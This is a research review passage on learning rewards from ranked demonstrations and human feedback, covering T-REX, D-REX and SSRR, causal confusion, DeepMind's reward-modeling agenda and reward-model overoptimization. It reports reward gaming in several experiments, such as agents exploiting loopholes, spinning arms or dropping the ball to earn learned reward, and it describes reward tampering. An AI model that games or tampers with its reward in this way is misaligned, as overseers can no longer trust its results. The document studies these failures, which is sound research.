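For the MuJoCo tests, Brown and colleagues trained a policy with PPO for only 64,000 simulation steps and saved it at regular intervals. They recorded one 1,000-step trajectory with each saved version and ranked the trajectories by their true returns. Stage 1 contained the worst 9 to 12 trajectories, and later stages added better ones, reaching totals of 24 for HalfCheetah, 18 for Hopper and 40 for Ant. The reward for the new policy was the average output of five trained networks plus the simulator's standard penalty on joint torques.

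GAIL received all the demonstrations, including the actions, while behavioral cloning from observation (BCO) received only the best demonstration, without actions. BCO uses the robot's own practice to learn which action leads from one state to the next, fills in the missing actions and then imitates them. The table gives the distance traveled, averaged over 25 trials.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward |
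| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
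| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

Agents trained with T-REX traveled farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. On HalfCheetah, the stage 1 demonstrations showed a crawl, and the agent learned a similar but faster one. With the stage 3 demonstrations, it covered a distance of 143.4, 72% of what PPO achieved with the true reward.

T-REX failed on Ant. Its gain in stage 1 was tiny compared with the 182.2 that was possible, and in stage 2 it covered 7.3, while its best demonstration covered 54.6. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward, which correlated less strongly with the true reward than it did on the other two tasks.

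GAIL also beat the best demonstration in all three stages of Hopper without using rankings, possibly because a policy can copy a demonstrator's individual hops without copying every fall. Outperforming a weak demonstrator therefore does not by itself show that a method has learned the demonstrator's goal. HalfCheetah is better evidence for the value of ranking, because GAIL scored far below the best demonstration there.

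### Atari games

The Atari demonstrations also came from partly trained PPO agents, with 12 full episodes per game. The reward network took stacks of four video frames as input, with the score and number of lives masked. Brown and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames and measured its true game score.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
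| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the score. It scored nothing in Hero, where the player has to get through a maze, blowing up walls and rescuing people.

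These scores are the best of three training runs, each averaged over 30 games. If the runs' scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical run would do worse than the table suggests. The comparison is still fairer than this implies, because the best demonstration is also the highest of 12 single games.

The ranking came from the true game score. T-REX received only the order, and there are about 479 million ways to order 12 demonstrations, so the ranking carries at most 29 bits of information. But the ranking in these experiments was always correct, whereas a person would sometimes rank demonstrations wrongly.

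GAIL did worse than the average demonstration in every game except Space Invaders, although Brown and colleagues had given it 10 games from the best demonstrating policy and tuned it on expert play. Poor demonstrations were only part of its problem. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, observed that no IRL algorithm had reached human-level performance on Atari. They pointed to the size of the input, 28,224 numbers per state, and to the high variance of adversarial training. The gap between T-REX and GAIL in these games therefore reflects the difficulty of adversarial training on video frames as much as the benefit of a ranking.

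### Human demonstrations and imperfect rankings

To test T-REX on human play, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of novices playing each of five Atari games, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three games, scoring 6,869 to 875 in Q*bert, 1,092 to 470 in Space Invaders and 20,000 to 4,210 in Video Pinball. It lost 551 to 1,360 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0 to 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. Both of these games, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze and balancing several objectives.

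They also had people do the ranking. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched the partly trained agents' games in pairs and chose the better one. Each pair received six votes. Brown and colleagues dropped the ties and the pairs that most workers were unsure about, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game.

| Game | Pairs ordered correctly | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
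| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It used at most 66 comparisons per game, whereas a related Atari study by Ibarz and others used 3,400. The paper's main text gives the workers' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but this range omits Enduro, where accuracy was 58.6%.

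Ranking accuracy only partly explains the results. The Enduro ranking was little better than chance, and T-REX learned nothing from it. The Beam Rider ranking was almost as poor, with 37% of pairs wrong, but T-REX scored slightly higher with it than with a perfect ranking. In a controlled test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighboring trajectories in the ranking and found that T-REX performed well with up to about 15% of pairs wrong. Its success in Beam Rider at more than twice that error rate suggests that something other than the ranking helped it there.

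On the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by time, which needs no judge, by assuming that an agent improves as it learns. Ranking by time beat the best demonstration in the same seven settings as the true ranking (fourth column of the robot table). They write that it also beat BCO and GAIL everywhere except on Ant in stage 2, but their figures show GAIL ahead on Hopper in stage 3 too, with 12.6 against 11.2.

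### Whether T-REX infers intentions

Brown and colleagues describe T-REX as extrapolating the intent behind the demonstrations. Its most spectacular success, a Q*bert score 40 times the best demonstration's, is weak evidence for this. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors while being chased by a snake called Coily. The trained agent discovered a repeatable way to score by luring Coily over the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The reward network had not learned what earns points, and it poorly predicted the true scores of games better than the demonstrations.

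T-REX's agent may simply have learned to stay alive. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) tested this possibility with an agent that learned nothing from demonstrations and received only a reward of 1 at every step. It beat T-REX's best demonstrations in five of the seven games that both papers cover. It scored 17,074 in Q*bert and 5,584 in Beam Rider, where T-REX scored 3,336. It also doubled the best demonstration's score in Breakout and narrowly beat the best ones in Pong and Space Invaders.

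T-REX did learn more than survival. In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing. The agent with the constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while T-REX scored 587 and 747. In Breakout, T-REX scored about three times as high as that agent.

In Pong, the learned reward favored long games that ended in neither a clear win nor a clear defeat. This is a reasonable inference from the demonstrations, because all 12 agents lost, and an agent that loses narrowly usually takes longer to do so. T-REX's average score was −2, which is close to a draw and better than the best demonstration's −6, but still short of a win.

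A made-up example shows why no ranking method can avoid this problem entirely. A robot carries soup to a table at 1, 2 and 3 kilometers per hour, and the hungry diner ranks the faster trips higher. Compare two possible rewards for a snippet at speed v:

A(v) = v

B(v) = v up to a speed of 3, and 6 − v above it

Under B, going faster than 3 kilometers per hour spills the soup. Both rewards give the three demonstrations returns of 1, 2 and 3, so both have the same total pairwise loss, about 0.75. At 6 kilometers per hour, A gives 6 and B gives 0. The diner's ranking contains no information about which reward is right, and adding more trips at the same three speeds would not help. Which reward the network learns depends on how it extrapolates beyond the data. Networks like T-REX's are piecewise linear, so they tend to continue the trend, as A does.

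This kind of extrapolation suits the benchmarks because a faster robot or a higher score is always better there, but in household tasks, doing more of something often helps only up to a point.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that fitting a ranking can fail even with good demonstrators. They construct groups of demonstrators whose combined behavior is arbitrarily close to optimal, yet every reward that minimizes a ranking loss like T-REX's scores some other behavior above the optimal one, by a margin that does not shrink. This is a worst case, and results on real data may be better. They also note that a ranking method gets no information from comparing two demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialize in different tasks.

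### D-REX and rankings made from noise

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which Brown and colleagues presented in the same follow-up paper, produces its own ranking. It first clones the demonstrations, then runs the cloned policy several times with varying fractions of its actions replaced by random ones, ranking runs with less noise higher. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX. For Atari, D-REX used five noise levels from 2% to 100%, with 20 runs at each.

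The idea is that noise makes the clone worse at what the demonstrator was trying to do. Suppose the clone picks the right action 80% of the time. If it acts at random on a quarter of its steps, and random actions are almost always wrong, that falls to about 60%. Features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and those that stay equally common probably don't matter.

D-REX still needs a cloned policy that performs clearly better than chance. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it also needs the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not need.

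The paper adds some theory about when a learner can beat its demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, success is certain when

optimal return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the optimal one. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 give a return of at most 100. Under this condition, a bad demonstrator is easier to beat. Nobody can check the condition beforehand, because d depends on the optimal policy.

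Another result is that, under idealized assumptions, each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining possible rewards, so seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them. But with 64 features, the size of the last hidden layer in the Atari reward networks, removing 99% of the volume of possible rewards evenly narrows the range in each direction by only 7%.

In the experiments, D-REX learned from one demonstration on each MuJoCo task and 10 on each Atari game. The scores are again the best of three training runs:

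| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
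| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 426 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, and in Pong it did worse than behavioral cloning. GAIL was again ahead on Hopper. It also did much better on Atari than in the T-REX experiments, which had evidently understated its ability. It had scored 0 in both Q*bert and Seaquest there, but this time it came close to the average demonstration in both, about what one would expect of an imitator.

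In many games, the learned reward function gave agents a small reward just for staying alive, and some sat at the start screen collecting it indefinitely. Brown and colleagues corrected this by hand, adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this gives the learner some information about the task.

### Doubts about the noise

D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behavior. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) agree that it usually does, but object that D-REX discards the amount of noise in each run. They show that for three runs with increasing noise, if the returns of the first and last are fixed, the pairwise loss is smallest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them, whether the middle run had 50% noise or 1%. A network that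 scores individual states can't set each return freely, so the loss pushes the middle return toward the halfway value but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

In ten environments, Chen and colleagues measured how a policy's performance falls as noise is added. An S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relation that D-REX's loss implies. Their method, SSRR, first runs AIRL on the poor demonstrations. It then scores noisy runs of the AIRL policy with the reward AIRL learned, fits an S-curve to those scores and trains a new reward network to reproduce the curve.

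On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, SSRR's rewards had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX as published. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored between 2,853 and 3,944, and those trained on D-REX's between 1,574 and 2,185. The best demonstrations had scored about 1,100 to 1,250, so D-REX also beat its demonstrators when another group ran it. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues used the true reward to select the best of five learned rewards, which is impossible when the true reward is unavailable.

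They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. On successful strokes, the ball came back an average of 32% faster than in the demonstrations, and its downward acceleration, their measure of spin, averaged 14% higher. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL.

A year later, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), from the same group, identified two further weaknesses of random noise. The amount of noise is an unreliable guide to quality, because a random action does great harm at a critical moment and almost none at other times. Random actions also produce only some kinds of bad behavior, and adding them to a good demonstration doesn't make it resemble one by a demonstrator who confidently does the wrong thing.

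### Causal confusion in learned rewards

A reward network can order almost every pair of trajectories correctly and still teach the wrong behavior. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies how this happens. Its coauthors include Daniel Brown, first author of the T-REX and D-REX papers. The paper calls a reward misidentified if it predicts preferences well on new data of the same kind but leads to poor behavior once an agent optimizes it. A common reason is causal confusion, in which the network relies on something that accompanies success in the data without causing it.

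Their robots had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon and scratch an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues produced trajectories by adding noise to expert policies, as D-REX does with clones, and labeled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward. Then they trained new policies on the learned rewards:

| Task | Pairs ordered correctly in test | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
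| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning had succeeded in maximizing the learned reward. In the reaching task, that reward gave a return of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the successful policy. The agent earned the higher return by folding its arm and spinning very fast. In the training data, good states had slightly higher joint speeds than bad ones. The network had learned this weak association, and the agent pushed the speed far beyond anything in the data.

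The feeding robot made a similar mistake. In almost all the recorded motions, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where reducing the signed distance to the mouth is the same as getting closer. A spoon 10 centimeters in front of the mouth has a signed distance of 10, a spoon at the mouth 0, and a spoon 10 centimeters behind it −10. The learned reward was higher for lower signed distances, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

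Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in the reaching task but not in feeding, where a relevant input caused the problem. Hiding a relevant input was worse. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts. An agent that could not observe the food either, but had the true reward, succeeded in 99%, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

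Errors in the preference labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy remained high. In some cases a reward network with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than one with 98.5%, so choosing the more accurate network may be a mistake. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for leaving the region of the training data, but it still exploited the learned reward and performed even worse.

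The table shows that T-REX's safeguard, a large number of pairwise constraints, is not sufficient. It does not show how common the failures are, because the researchers chose tasks on which such failures occur. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem in reward learning from fixed datasets. It compares the problem to the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent can mistake running right for the goal, which is to get the coin.

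### Later methods

T-REX produces a single reward function and doesn't indicate whether others fit the ranking equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which samples many reward functions in proportion to how well they explain the ranking. It trains a network to extract features, then freezes the network and varies only the weights on those features. Each candidate then needs only a quick calculation, so a laptop can sample 100,000 reward functions in five minutes.

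A policy that does well under some of these rewards and badly under others is risky, and Brown and colleagues propose checking for such differences to detect reward gaming. If both soup rewards were among the samples, they would score a speed of 6 differently, which would reveal the danger. But B needs a feature that distinguishes speeds above 3 from those below, and training a network only on slow trips does little to make it learn one.

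Others have removed the simulator from the second step too. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranked part of a dataset, uses it to label all the recorded states and trains a policy on them without further practice. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the T-REX loss to software agents in companies and also learns the policy from stored data. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replace the ranking with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which are less work for people than comparing pairs. On simulated robots, they report that their method matches or outperforms earlier methods based on ratings or preferences.

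Long tasks remain difficult. *SPLASH!* (2025), whose method builds on D-REX, attributes T-REX's failures in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge partly to the snippets it compares. Any two moments in a short running task are comparable, but in a long game one snippet may show a player looking for a key and another a player fighting an enemy three rooms later. The final ranking of the two games is then little evidence of which moment was played better.

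## DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg proposed that people keep judging an agent's behavior throughout training. This would let them object if the agent found an unwelcome way to earn reward, which the person who ranks demonstrations for T-REX cannot do. The paper argues for a research direction and contains no new experiments. Its main evidence is an Atari study that Leike and Legg had coauthored the same year.

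### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Leike and colleagues define the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as their user intends. A solution is a policy that produces this behavior. The environment alone doesn't determine this policy, since two people may want different things from the same robot in the same kitchen.

Surprising behavior can be a success or a failure, depending on whether it serves what the system's makers wanted. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. The boat that circled the green blocks in CoastRunners was just as surprising, but its circling did not serve its makers' goal.

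In reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, and a network called the reward model learns from it to score behavior. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize those scores while the user continues to give feedback. The agent therefore learns how to achieve goals that the reward model learns from the user.

This separation has practical advantages. An agent practices for millions of steps, but the user has to judge only a few of them, because the reward model scores the rest. Researchers can switch to a better reinforcement-learning algorithm when one appears. If the agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. The user also doesn't have to work out which early action led to a late success, because reinforcement learning does that.

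### Where demonstrations fit

GAIL and AIRL learn about the task from demonstrations alone. In the agenda, demonstrations are one of several kinds of feedback, along with comparisons, numerical scores and examples of goal states. In this framework, inverse reinforcement learning is reward modeling with demonstrations as the feedback.

Leike and colleagues doubt that imitation will remain competitive in the long run, and they give four reasons:

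- Demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, whereas non-experts can often judge a result.
- Much of the thinking behind a skilled action, such as an analogy with a different problem, leaves little trace in the action itself.
- Learned behavior may carry over to new situations less well than a learned reward does.
- Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates, apart from gains in speed and consistency.

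The point about new situations is the least certain, because AIRL's rewards transferred unevenly. Leike and colleagues still regard imitation as a strong alternative, because imitators could serve as research assistants for other alignment work.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" raises two reservations about IRL. First, behavior doesn't determine the reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the problem has no solution without assumptions about the person's rationality. Second, IRL assumes that people act to get what they want, even when this is an inefficient way to communicate it. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning could make it for several days while a robot watches, but asking for it is much easier.

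### The two assumptions

The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a learner can capture a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support this by pointing out that most people can work out what others want, and that neural networks have learned other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledge that networks do badly on unfamiliar inputs and that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause errors, but they think the assumption can still hold.

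A reward model may need to be far more accurate than a classifier that is good enough for sorting photographs of cats and dogs. Reinforcement learning selects behavior that the reward model scores highly, so it tends to find the cases that the model overrates, whereas nobody selects ordinary photographs to fool a classifier.

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. For example, almost anyone can recognize a backflip, though few people can do one. Leike and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no answers, since judging such an answer may take as much work as finding it. They argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

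They also offer a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. A history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, which means, for example, that it doesn't resist being switched off or cause needless damage. Define a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward every few steps if its history so far is in H, and zero otherwise. An agent that maximizes this reward will keep its history in H.

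The proof requires only that H isn't empty, which is too weak a condition when the environment is random. If every acceptable history depends on a lucky coin toss, no policy can guarantee one. There has to be at least one policy that stays in H whatever happens.

With that correction, the proof shows that a reward function can express aligned behavior if it is allowed to depend on the whole history. The proof doesn't help anyone find that function, because specifying H is the original problem. Leike and colleagues list what the proof leaves out. The network must have enough capacity to represent the reward, learn it from a realistic amount of data, and generalize correctly to new histories. Reinforcement learning must then find a policy that behaves almost as well as the optimal one. The reward in the proof would make this last step very hard, since an untrained agent would probably leave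 H early and then receive no reward to learn from.

### Recursive reward modeling

People cannot judge the outcomes of some tasks unaided. Few could tell, for example, whether a program in machine code is safe or how a new gene will affect an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling. The user first trains an agent, A₁, to help evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂. The user can judge how well A₁ does this without help. Once trained, A₂ helps the user evaluate A₃, and so on.

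One of the agenda's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user who had to read an entire novel for each piece of feedback could give very little. Assistants could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each task is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the assistants with ordinary reward modeling.

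The assistants must together evaluate everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist can earn a high reward with any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could point out what the proposal omits.

They support the idea with a complexity-theory analogy that Irving and others had introduced in a proposal for training AI systems through debate. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once. With 20 cities there can be about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, but checking a proposed trip requires looking up only 20 roads. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving the hardest problems in NP.

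In ordinary reward modeling, the agent similarly proposes a behavior x and the user checks whether it is good. In logical notation, the task is to find an x that satisfies φ(x). With one assistant, the task corresponds to

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that there is a behavior x that passes the user's check whatever response y the assistant gives. Each further level adds another quantifier ("there is" or "for all") and so allows for harder problems.

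The analogy works best when checking a solution is enough to prove it correct. Nobody knows a general way to confirm quickly that a map has no round trip. It is similarly hard to confirm that a program never leaks a password, since a single leak would disprove the claim but failing to find one proves little. An assistant that searches for leaks helps only if it is good at finding them.

It is not known whether errors accumulate from level to level. If each level preserved 95% of what the user wanted and the losses multiplied, about 60% would remain after ten levels. But training might also correct errors, for instance if several agents check one another's work. Leike and colleagues hope to show that an aligned assistant is always enough to train an aligned successor, in which case every agent in the sequence would be aligned by induction. They report no experiments with two or more levels.

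### Comparisons and demonstrations on Atari

The experiments behind the agenda used tasks that people can judge without help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, with the pairwise loss that T-REX later used, while the agent trained on the model's predictions and produced new clips. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward for them. Results were poor when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and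 repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to this method. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. It then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In some runs the model also learned from automatically generated comparisons that ranked the tester's clips above the early agent's. In most runs a program replaced the human judge and chose whichever clip earned more points in the game. This allowed many more experiments, but those experiments tested learning from consistent judgments rather than from human ones.

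Demonstrations and comparisons complemented each other. Agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an untrained player rarely scores, so the judge had little basis for preferring one attempt over another. Imitation alone worked badly in most games. Adding comparisons improved on it in seven games according to the paper's abstract, and in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

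The table shows average scores. The agents in the third column used demonstrations, comparisons by the program and automatic comparisons. Those in the last column used the same algorithm and demonstrations but received the true game score.

| Game | Average demonstration | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
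| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Brown and colleagues object that this method needs the demonstrator's actions and often does much worse than the demonstrator. It fell short of the average demonstration in six of the nine games. But in all of those six except Hero, the agent with the true reward also fell short, so the learned reward was not the only problem.

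### How well the learned reward matched the true one

An agent's score depends on both the reward model and how well the agent maximizes it. Ibarz and colleagues therefore also compared the learned reward directly with the true reward, over stretches of 1,000 steps. Leike and colleagues describe the agreement as good in Beam Rider, Hero and Q*bert, and poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. One difficulty is that even error-free comparisons show only which clip is better, not by how much, so a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both simply beat one worth 10.

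When human contractors made the comparisons, the learned reward failed to match the game's score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors had their own views about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball go past and making an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong.

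This is only partial evidence against the first assumption. The contractors probably wanted the character to stay alive, and the reward model learned that. But they are very unlikely to have wanted the agent to drop the ball on purpose.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when feedback stops. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a fixed reward model might seem easier to learn from than a changing one. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed, because it had found behavior that the reward model scored too highly.

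When judges kept giving feedback during training, they could mark an agent's exploitation of the reward model as bad soon after it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues found that scores then dropped only temporarily, and that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

Hero was among the games with good agreement and also among those where the frozen model failed. Both results are possible because Ibarz and colleagues measured agreement on the play of an agent that trained alongside the reward model. A new agent explores different behavior, where agreement may be worse. AIRL's rewards had the same weakness when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on them. T-REX's reward was also frozen, which may be one reason it scored 0 in Hero.

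### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues expect five main difficulties with harder tasks, and they suggest several possible remedies for each.

Reward modeling may require too much feedback to be practical. A reward model that estimates its uncertainty could help select the clips on which a user's judgment would be most informative. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, but this made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over choosing clips at random.

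The feedback may also come from the wrong states. A reward model has to be accurate about behavior the agent hasn't tried, so that it encourages good discoveries and discourages bad ones. Collecting feedback throughout training helps by adding examples of the agent's current behavior, but the model may still be inaccurate in states the agent has never visited.

Reward hacking means getting more reward than the user intended by exploiting a loophole. It includes reward gaming, as in the frozen Atari models, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Super Mario World, for example, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to change its own score. Leike and colleagues call reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. To counter it, they suggest training other agents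 to search for weaknesses in the reward model, so that the user can review what these agents find and add it to the feedback.

Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. A large negative reward may not prevent this if the agent expects an even larger positive reward afterwards. The paper therefore proposes learning constraints that block such actions, which requires someone to recognize in advance which actions are dangerous.

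Finally, an agent may behave badly even with a correct reward, for instance because it hasn't explored enough. Leike and colleagues call this the reward–result gap and define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect IRL would infer from the agent's behavior. Many rewards fit the same behavior, as they note, so the definition doesn't provide a way to measure the gap. They suggest adapting the reward to the agent's shortcomings, for example by steering the agent away from unsafe states.

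### Over-optimized reward models

Later work on language models tested the first assumption more precisely. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as this training continues. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its comparisons, then optimized language models against these smaller models.

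The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The formula there is

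R(d) = d(α − βd)

In the second formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the first, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues developed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and those trained on more data reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were little better than chance. A common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the settings.

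These results mean that no single level of accuracy is "sufficiently high" for every purpose, because a reward model may be good enough for a moderate amount of optimization and harmful beyond it. However, the experiments don't refute the agenda, because they used frozen reward models, which Leike and colleagues had warned against. The setup was also artificial, since the gold model gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike people, and came from the same family of networks as the models that learned from it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data, which one would need to calculate how much feedback a given amount of optimization requires.

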